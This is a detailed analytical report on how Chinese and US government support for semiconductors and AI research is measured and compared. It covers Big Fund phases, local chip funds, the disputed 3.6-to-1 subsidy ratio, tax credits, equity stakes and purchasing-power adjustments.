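Cities and provinces invest in chips both through the Big Fund and separately. Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund III' Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024) reports that Phase III has fewer local investors than the earlier phases, but Shanghai's state-owned Guosheng Group still holds 8.72 percent, a pledge of about 30 billion yuan. Adding Shanghai's total chip spending to the Big Fund's would count that pledge twice.

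The new Hua Hong factory shows how these sources combine. A vehicle owned by Wuxi's state companies took 20 percent, the Big Fund 15 percent, and an investment arm of the state-owned China Development Bank 14 percent. Hua Hong's own companies hold the other 51 percent. *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026) reports that the Wuxi vehicle has 6 billion yuan and is paying $834 million for its stake. These sums are nearly equal, so a list of announcements that included both would count Wuxi's contribution twice. In 2023, the same group of investors put 5.8 billion yuan into an earlier Hua Hong project in the city.

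The city is therefore putting more money into this factory than the national Big Fund is. Other projects may get no money from the Big Fund. When YMTC registered a $2.9 billion project in September 2025, DIGITIMES reported that state investors from Hubei province were backing it without the Big Fund.

Other local funds are smaller or less specific:

- Shanghai's third chip fund has reportedly grown 11-fold to 6 billion yuan, according to Dataquest's *Shanghai IC Fund III reportedly expands 11-fold to RMB 6bn*.
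- Three Shanghai mother funds plan to put 4.71 billion yuan ($677 million) into 17 sub-funds with a combined size of 22.89 billion, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) explains. Only four of the 17 are for chips.
- China Life, an insurer owned by the central government, is setting up a 5 billion yuan ($737 million) chip fund with a sister company. Feng (2026), in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds*, adds that companies backed by provincial governments have announced funds too.

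No one has published a complete list of such funds, and the announcements mix targets, commitments and investments.

Local investment has also produced the best-known failure. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing set out to rival the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC and hired one of Taiwan's most famous chip engineers. Construction began in early 2018, but the company shut down in June 2021 without having sold a chip, after fraud and mismanagement had left it far short of money. Lim names the Wuhan government as Hongxin's backer, so the failure is better evidence about local industrial policy than about how well the national Big Fund picks companies, though writers often cite it alongside that fund's corruption cases.

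### The $142 billion and $150 billion totals

The most widely quoted total for the whole industry is $142 billion of government support from 2014 to 2023. The Center for Strategic and International Studies repeated it in March 2026. The number comes from a chart by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies.

The Big Fund can account for only part of the $142 billion. Its first two phases had $48 billion of capital, a third of the total, and phase III began after the period ended. Including phase III would bring the fund's capital to $96 billion, still $46 billion short. Local funds, grants, tax breaks and cheap loans could all fill the gap, and each needs a different method of counting. If the $142 billion includes the Big Fund's full capital, some of it is unspent pledges and share purchases, so "subsidies" is the wrong word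 for the total.

In 2021 the same association put China's support at over $150 billion for 2014 to 2030, or about $9 billion a year, compared with $14 billion a year in its later chart. If both figures measured the same thing, China would have spent nearly all of the 17-year total in the first ten years. Spending may have accelerated after the US tightened its export controls, or the association may have changed what it counted. The two totals overlap for a decade, so adding them would count some spending twice.

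Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were discussing a further package of chip support worth 200 to 500 billion yuan ($28 to 70 billion). The upper figure would exceed phase III of the Big Fund. The known investments from 2026 came through the Big Fund, city funds, a state insurer and the China Development Bank, and none of them is evidence that the government adopted the package. A sum under discussion is even less certain than a funding target, and it does not belong in a total of money spent.

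### Counting company by company

Another way to measure support is to start with the firms that receive it, as the OECD did in a 2019 study of 21 large chip companies, only a few of them Chinese. Company accounts often disclose grants and tax breaks. For loans, the OECD counted the interest each company saved by borrowing at below-market rates.

The OECD treated state shareholdings in much the same way, comparing the return a company earned with the return private investors would require. If the state owns 10 billion yuan of shares in a chip factory that earns 4 percent a year, and private investors would require 10 percent, the support is 600 million yuan a year, not the full 10 billion. This is the most defensible way to turn the Big Fund's investments into a subsidy, but the result depends heavily on the return private investors are assumed to require. The study estimated that all governments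 together gave the 21 companies more than $50 billion in support between 2014 and 2018.

Ebrahimi points out that a study limited to listed companies misses most of China's chip industry, including Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which he describes as the country's only maker of lithography machines. His own study covers equipment makers whether or not they are listed. For share purchases, he chose 22 companies. These were all the ones known to have received Big Fund money, plus those with the most advanced Chinese technology in fields such as etching and lithography.

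For each listed company, he looked up the ten largest shareholders every quarter and worked out how much they had bought. He counted only purchases of newly issued shares, because trades in existing shares bring the company no new money. For unlisted companies, he used press reports of funding rounds. He estimated missing subsidy figures by assuming that unlisted companies had the same financial ratios as listed ones. For example, if he knew only a company's profit, he calculated its tax bill from the average ratio of tax to profit.

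| Equipment makers ($ billion) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State share purchases | 3.26 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| Private share purchases | 3.01 | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| Subsidies (grants and tax breaks) | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Over the three years the state bought $5.9 billion of shares and gave $1.7 billion in subsidies, so a study of subsidies alone would miss most of the state money these companies received. The state's share of all equity investment rose from 52 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023. The companies were chosen because the Big Fund had backed them, however, which makes the state look more important than it is across the industry.

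The central government supplied little of this money. Of the $3.26 billion of state share purchases in 2021, the Big Fund made $0.65 billion and state-owned companies and banks made $2.61 billion. The split was similar in 2022. Counting only the Big Fund would miss about four-fifths of state share purchases in this part of the industry.

Researchers also cannot estimate the total by multiplying the Big Fund's investments by a fixed factor. Ebrahimi checked whether state-owned companies bought more shares in the three months after the Big Fund invested in a company. Their share of investment fell by 25 percent in one year, rose by 8 percent in another and fell by 11 percent in the third. At AMEC, one of the most important equipment makers, the state-owned shareholders all bought or all sold in only 4 of 11 such periods. Three years of data cannot rule out hidden coordination, but they do not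 support the idea that each yuan from the Big Fund brings in a predictable amount of other state money.

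## Does China's government spend more than the US government?

China's government has spent far more than the US government on buying stakes in technology companies. It has also committed more to chips, but a popular claim that it outspent the US 3.6 to 1 compares different kinds of funding. Including American tax credits shrinks or eliminates the gap. Which government spends more on AI research is unknown, because the main estimates of Chinese spending stop at 2018.

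### AI research

Acharya and Arnold compared their range for Chinese government spending in 2018, 13.5 to 57.5 billion yuan ($2.0 to $8.4 billion), with American plans for fiscal year 2020. The White House announced nearly $1 billion for civilian AI research, and Bloomberg Government found about $4 billion for AI and machine learning R&D in the Pentagon's plans. The American total of about $5 billion is in the middle of the Chinese range. Acharya and Arnold concluded that China's government probably wasn't dramatically outspending the US government.

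Even the low end of the Chinese civilian range, 11.7 billion yuan ($1.7 billion), is above the American civilian figure, while the high end of the Chinese defence range, $2.7 billion, is below the Pentagon's. The civilian result would reverse under the lower AI shares that Colvin and colleagues found, which would give China about 3 billion yuan ($0.4 billion), less than half the American sum. The comparison also depends on the year, since the Pentagon had planned only about $1.4 billion for fiscal 2019, which would put the American total near the bottom of the Chinese range.

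The latest American figures come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the annual report of the programme that coordinates federal computing research.

| US federal AI R&D ($ billion) | Fiscal 2024, actual | Fiscal 2025, estimated | Fiscal 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| All other agencies | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
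| Total | 3.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

Like the Chinese totals, these depend on definitions. About $2.4 billion of the 2025 figure is for programmes mainly about AI. The other $1.8 billion is the AI portion of programmes in fields such as robotics and data management, and the National Institutes of Health account for more than half of it.

The 2026 column is only the president's request. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* describes sustained support in Congress for federal research, so actual spending may be higher.

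The Pentagon's figure is far below the $4 billion planned for 2020, but the two counts cover different things. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* notes that the NITRD totals exclude classified programmes. They probably exclude much weapons development too. Two other Pentagon budget requests are far larger, though neither is an AI research budget. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reports a request of $13.4 billion, of which $9.4 billion was for aerial drones. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics in contested areas, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

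The White House's 2026 pledge of $5 billion for AI in science also cannot simply be added to the total. The money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, and the NITRD figures already cover those agencies' AI research.

No comparable Chinese figure exists for 2024 or 2025. The US figure of $4.2 billion falls within the range estimated for Chinese spending in 2018, but Chinese spending has very probably grown since then.

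AI's share of all government R&D offers a rough check on that range. The Congressional Research Service puts total federal R&D at $192.2 billion in fiscal 2025, so AI received about 2.2 percent. Acharya and Arnold's low estimate implies almost the same share for China in 2018, and their high estimate implies about 9 percent. The US share is too low because it omits classified work. Even so, it would be surprising if China had devoted four times as large a share to AI seven years earlier, which is another reason to doubt the top of the range.

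### The 3.6 to 1 claim about chips

The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* comes from *The Power of Innovation* (Kennedy, 2026), a CSIS study. The ratio is $142 billion of Chinese support to $39 billion of American support. ITIF's *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025) makes the same comparison.

Both numbers originally come from a chart in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. The chart labels the American sum "in grants" and the Chinese sum "in equity funds". The $39 billion is the manufacturing money in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds American chip factories and research. A footnote lists another $13.2 billion for research and workforce training.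 The chart also lists a 25 percent tax credit for chip investment but gives no dollar value for it.

The Chinese sum appears to combine the capital of the Big Fund's three phases ($20 billion, $32 billion and $40 billion) with $50 billion in at least 15 local funds. Phase III is among the funds listed in the chart, although Tom's Hardware writes that it is not included. Adding its registered capital of $47.5 billion to the sum would therefore count it twice, raising the ratio to 4.9. Using that figure in place of the early $40 billion estimate raises the ratio only to 3.8.

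Most of the other corrections lower it:

| China ($ billion) | United States ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 142 (equity funds) | 39 (factory grants) | 3.6 |
| 149.5 (with phase III at its registered capital) | 39 | 3.8 |
| 142 | 52 (grants, research and training) | 2.7 |
| 142 | 123 (the same, plus estimated tax credits for 2022–2026) | 1.2 |
| 142 | 187 (the same, but with a 25% credit on all announced investment) | 0.8 |

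The tax credit estimate in the fourth row comes from *A New Economic Security Consensus* (Duchâtel and Sel, 2026), an article for the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank. Duchâtel and Sel report that American tax support could reach €61 billion between 2022 and 2026. That is about $71 billion at the exchange rate they seem to use elsewhere.

The last row is a rough upper limit. The tax credit has no overall cap, so its cost depends on how much companies build. *Innovation Lightbulb*, a CSIS analysis by Borges, Deng and Heng, reports that companies have announced more than $540 billion of chip investment in the US since the CHIPS Act passed. A 25 percent credit on all of it would cost $135 billion. In 2025, Congress raised the rate to 35 percent for projects that enter service in 2026 or later, and at that rate the cost would be $189 billion. The true cost will be lower if companies cancel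 projects or spend part of the money on things that don't qualify.

The last two rows also make China's spending look smaller by comparison, because they include American tax breaks but not Chinese ones. Duchâtel and Sel describe income tax exemptions of up to ten years for Chinese firms that make advanced chips, larger research deductions, and relief from import duties on equipment and materials. Varadarajan and colleagues add cheap land, power and loans. The $142 billion includes none of this. American states also give support, but the fixed sums that Varadarajan and colleagues list for Texas, Oregon, Arizona and Colorado total only about $1.8 billion. New York and California also offer tax credits.

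Another problem is that a dollar the state spends on shares is not worth the same to a company as a dollar of grants. The OECD's method counts only the return the state gives up on the shares as support. If they earn 6 percentage points a year less than private investors would require, they take almost 17 years to provide as much support as a grant of the same size.

Another way to compare the two governments is to count money closer to the point where companies receive it. Borges and colleagues write that $14.65 billion was about 45 percent of the CHIPS Act money awarded, which implies total awards of about $33 billion. The Big Fund had probably invested 220 to 350 billion yuan ($31 to 49 billion) in chips by late 2026. By this measure the two central governments are fairly close, although companies receive the American awards in stages and the comparison leaves out China's local funds.

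### Is American support comparable?

Duchâtel and Sel argue that US support is comparable to China's when tax credits are included. They estimate Chinese government spending at €87 billion to €140 billion between 2014 and 2024, and US support at close to €100 billion.

The two totals cover very different periods. The Chinese range averages €8 to 13 billion a year over eleven years. The American total, if it covers 2022 to 2026, averages €20 billion a year. On these figures, the US has recently spent more per year than China averaged over the eleven years. A comparison of 2014 to 2021 would give the opposite answer, because the CHIPS Act did not yet exist.

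The American total is also a less certain kind of number because it includes €61 billion that tax support "could reach" if companies finish their factories. The Chinese range describes past years, but Duchâtel and Sel concede that tax breaks make it hard to measure. The evidence therefore supports a ranking less well than it supports their claim that the two programmes are of similar scale.

Both governments also get others to pay. The US has offered Taiwan, Japan and South Korea lower tariffs in return for $1.4 trillion of promised investment and credit guarantees. This money is not US public spending, and not all of it is for chips. Duchâtel and Sel note that the commitments exist "on paper" and that the Korean deal explicitly focuses on shipbuilding. Importers and their customers bear the cost of the tariffs themselves, much as firms subject to China's purchasing mandates bear the cost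 of complying.

### Investment in companies

Between 2000 and 2023, Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in companies that Beraja and colleagues classed as AI firms. Even if their broad definition makes this figure several times too high, the US government has no equity programme of similar size.

Acharya and Arnold object to this comparison because they regard a guidance fund's investment as equivalent to a private investor buying shares in an AI business. A fair comparison would then include American venture capital and other private equity investment. They expected the US total to be higher on that basis but did not calculate it.

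Recent private spending supports their expectation. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it planned about $200 billion of capital spending that year, much of it on data centres for AI. That exceeds the $142 billion that China's chip funds were meant to raise over more than a decade, and is almost 50 times the federal AI research budget.

The reply to Acharya and Arnold is that a government fund, unlike a private investor, may accept a loss to build up a domestic supplier or help the military. In *China's High-Tech Drive in 10 Charts*, Kennedy counts more than 80 Chinese funds, with a combined size of $108.5 billion, for "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. Acharya and Arnold themselves explain that guidance funds also attract outside investors by giving up part of their own returns and often bearing most of the losses.

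In practice the difference is smaller. Acharya and Arnold also found that fund managers have strong reasons to prefer safe investments, and that much of the money goes to established companies and industrial parks. Beraja and colleagues found that government and private funds put similar shares of their money into AI, which also suggests a smaller difference. Private capital belongs in a comparison of the money available to each country's AI companies, but not in a comparison of government spending.

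The US government has begun to buy shares too. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from CHIPS Act funding that the government had already promised Intel but not yet paid, so adding the stake to the $39 billion would count that money twice. The deal turned a subsidy that Intel could have kept into an investment that may earn the government a profit. In December 2025 the Commerce Department signed a non-binding letter offering up to $150 million in CHIPS Act incentives to xLight, a start-up that develops light sources for chip-making machines, and expected shares in return. These deals are small compared with the Big Fund, but they weaken the distinction between American grants and Chinese share purchases.

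### Prices, size and years

A dollar buys more in China than in the US. Kennedy cites OECD figures that adjust for this difference. By that measure, all Chinese R&D, public and private, came to $1.03 trillion in 2024, slightly more than the American total of $1.01 trillion. At market exchange rates, China's total would be about half the American total. The same adjustment would roughly double Acharya and Arnold's range for AI research, to between $4 billion and $17 billion, and most of that range would be above the American figure of $5 billion.

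That correction is too large for spending on AI and chips. Researchers' salaries and construction cost less in China, but advanced processors and imported chip-making machines don't, and export controls can make them more expensive. The larger the share of a budget spent on such equipment, the closer the appropriate exchange rate is to the market rate.

Adjusting for the size of the economy also makes China's spending look larger relative to America's. The American economy is about one and a half times as big as China's at market exchange rates, so if China spends 1.2 times as much on chips in dollars, it spends about 1.8 times as much as a share of GDP. A ratio of 3.6 becomes 5.4. Shares of GDP are useful for judging how much priority a government gives an industry, but dollar sums are better for judging how many factories it can pay for.

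Cumulative totals favour China because it started spending earlier. They can be useful because past spending can have lasting effects, as when a factory built in 2016 is still making chips. *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), a chapter by the USCC, a US congressional commission, argues that China's industrial policy spending has had a cumulative effect that will keep driving advances in research and manufacturing. But cumulative totals are weak evidence of which government is spending more now.

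### Industrial policy as a whole

The evidence that China spends more is stronger for industrial policy in general than for AI or chips. *Red Ink*, a CSIS study by DiPippo, Mazzocco and colleagues, estimated that China spent more than 1.7 percent of its GDP on industrial policy in 2019. It used a common framework to compare subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and state investment funds in China, the US and six other economies. The study found China distinctive in both its measurable spending and its use of policies it could not quantify. The US State Department funded the study, which is a reason for some caution.

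The US would have had to spend about $365 billion in 2019 to match China's estimated 1.7 percent of GDP. That is nearly twice the federal R&D budget for 2025 and about three times the $123 billion estimate for CHIPS Act funding and tax credits, which covers several years. The International Monetary Fund's higher estimate, roughly 4 percent of GDP in 2023, would widen the gap, but it covers only China, so the two countries can't be compared using the same method.
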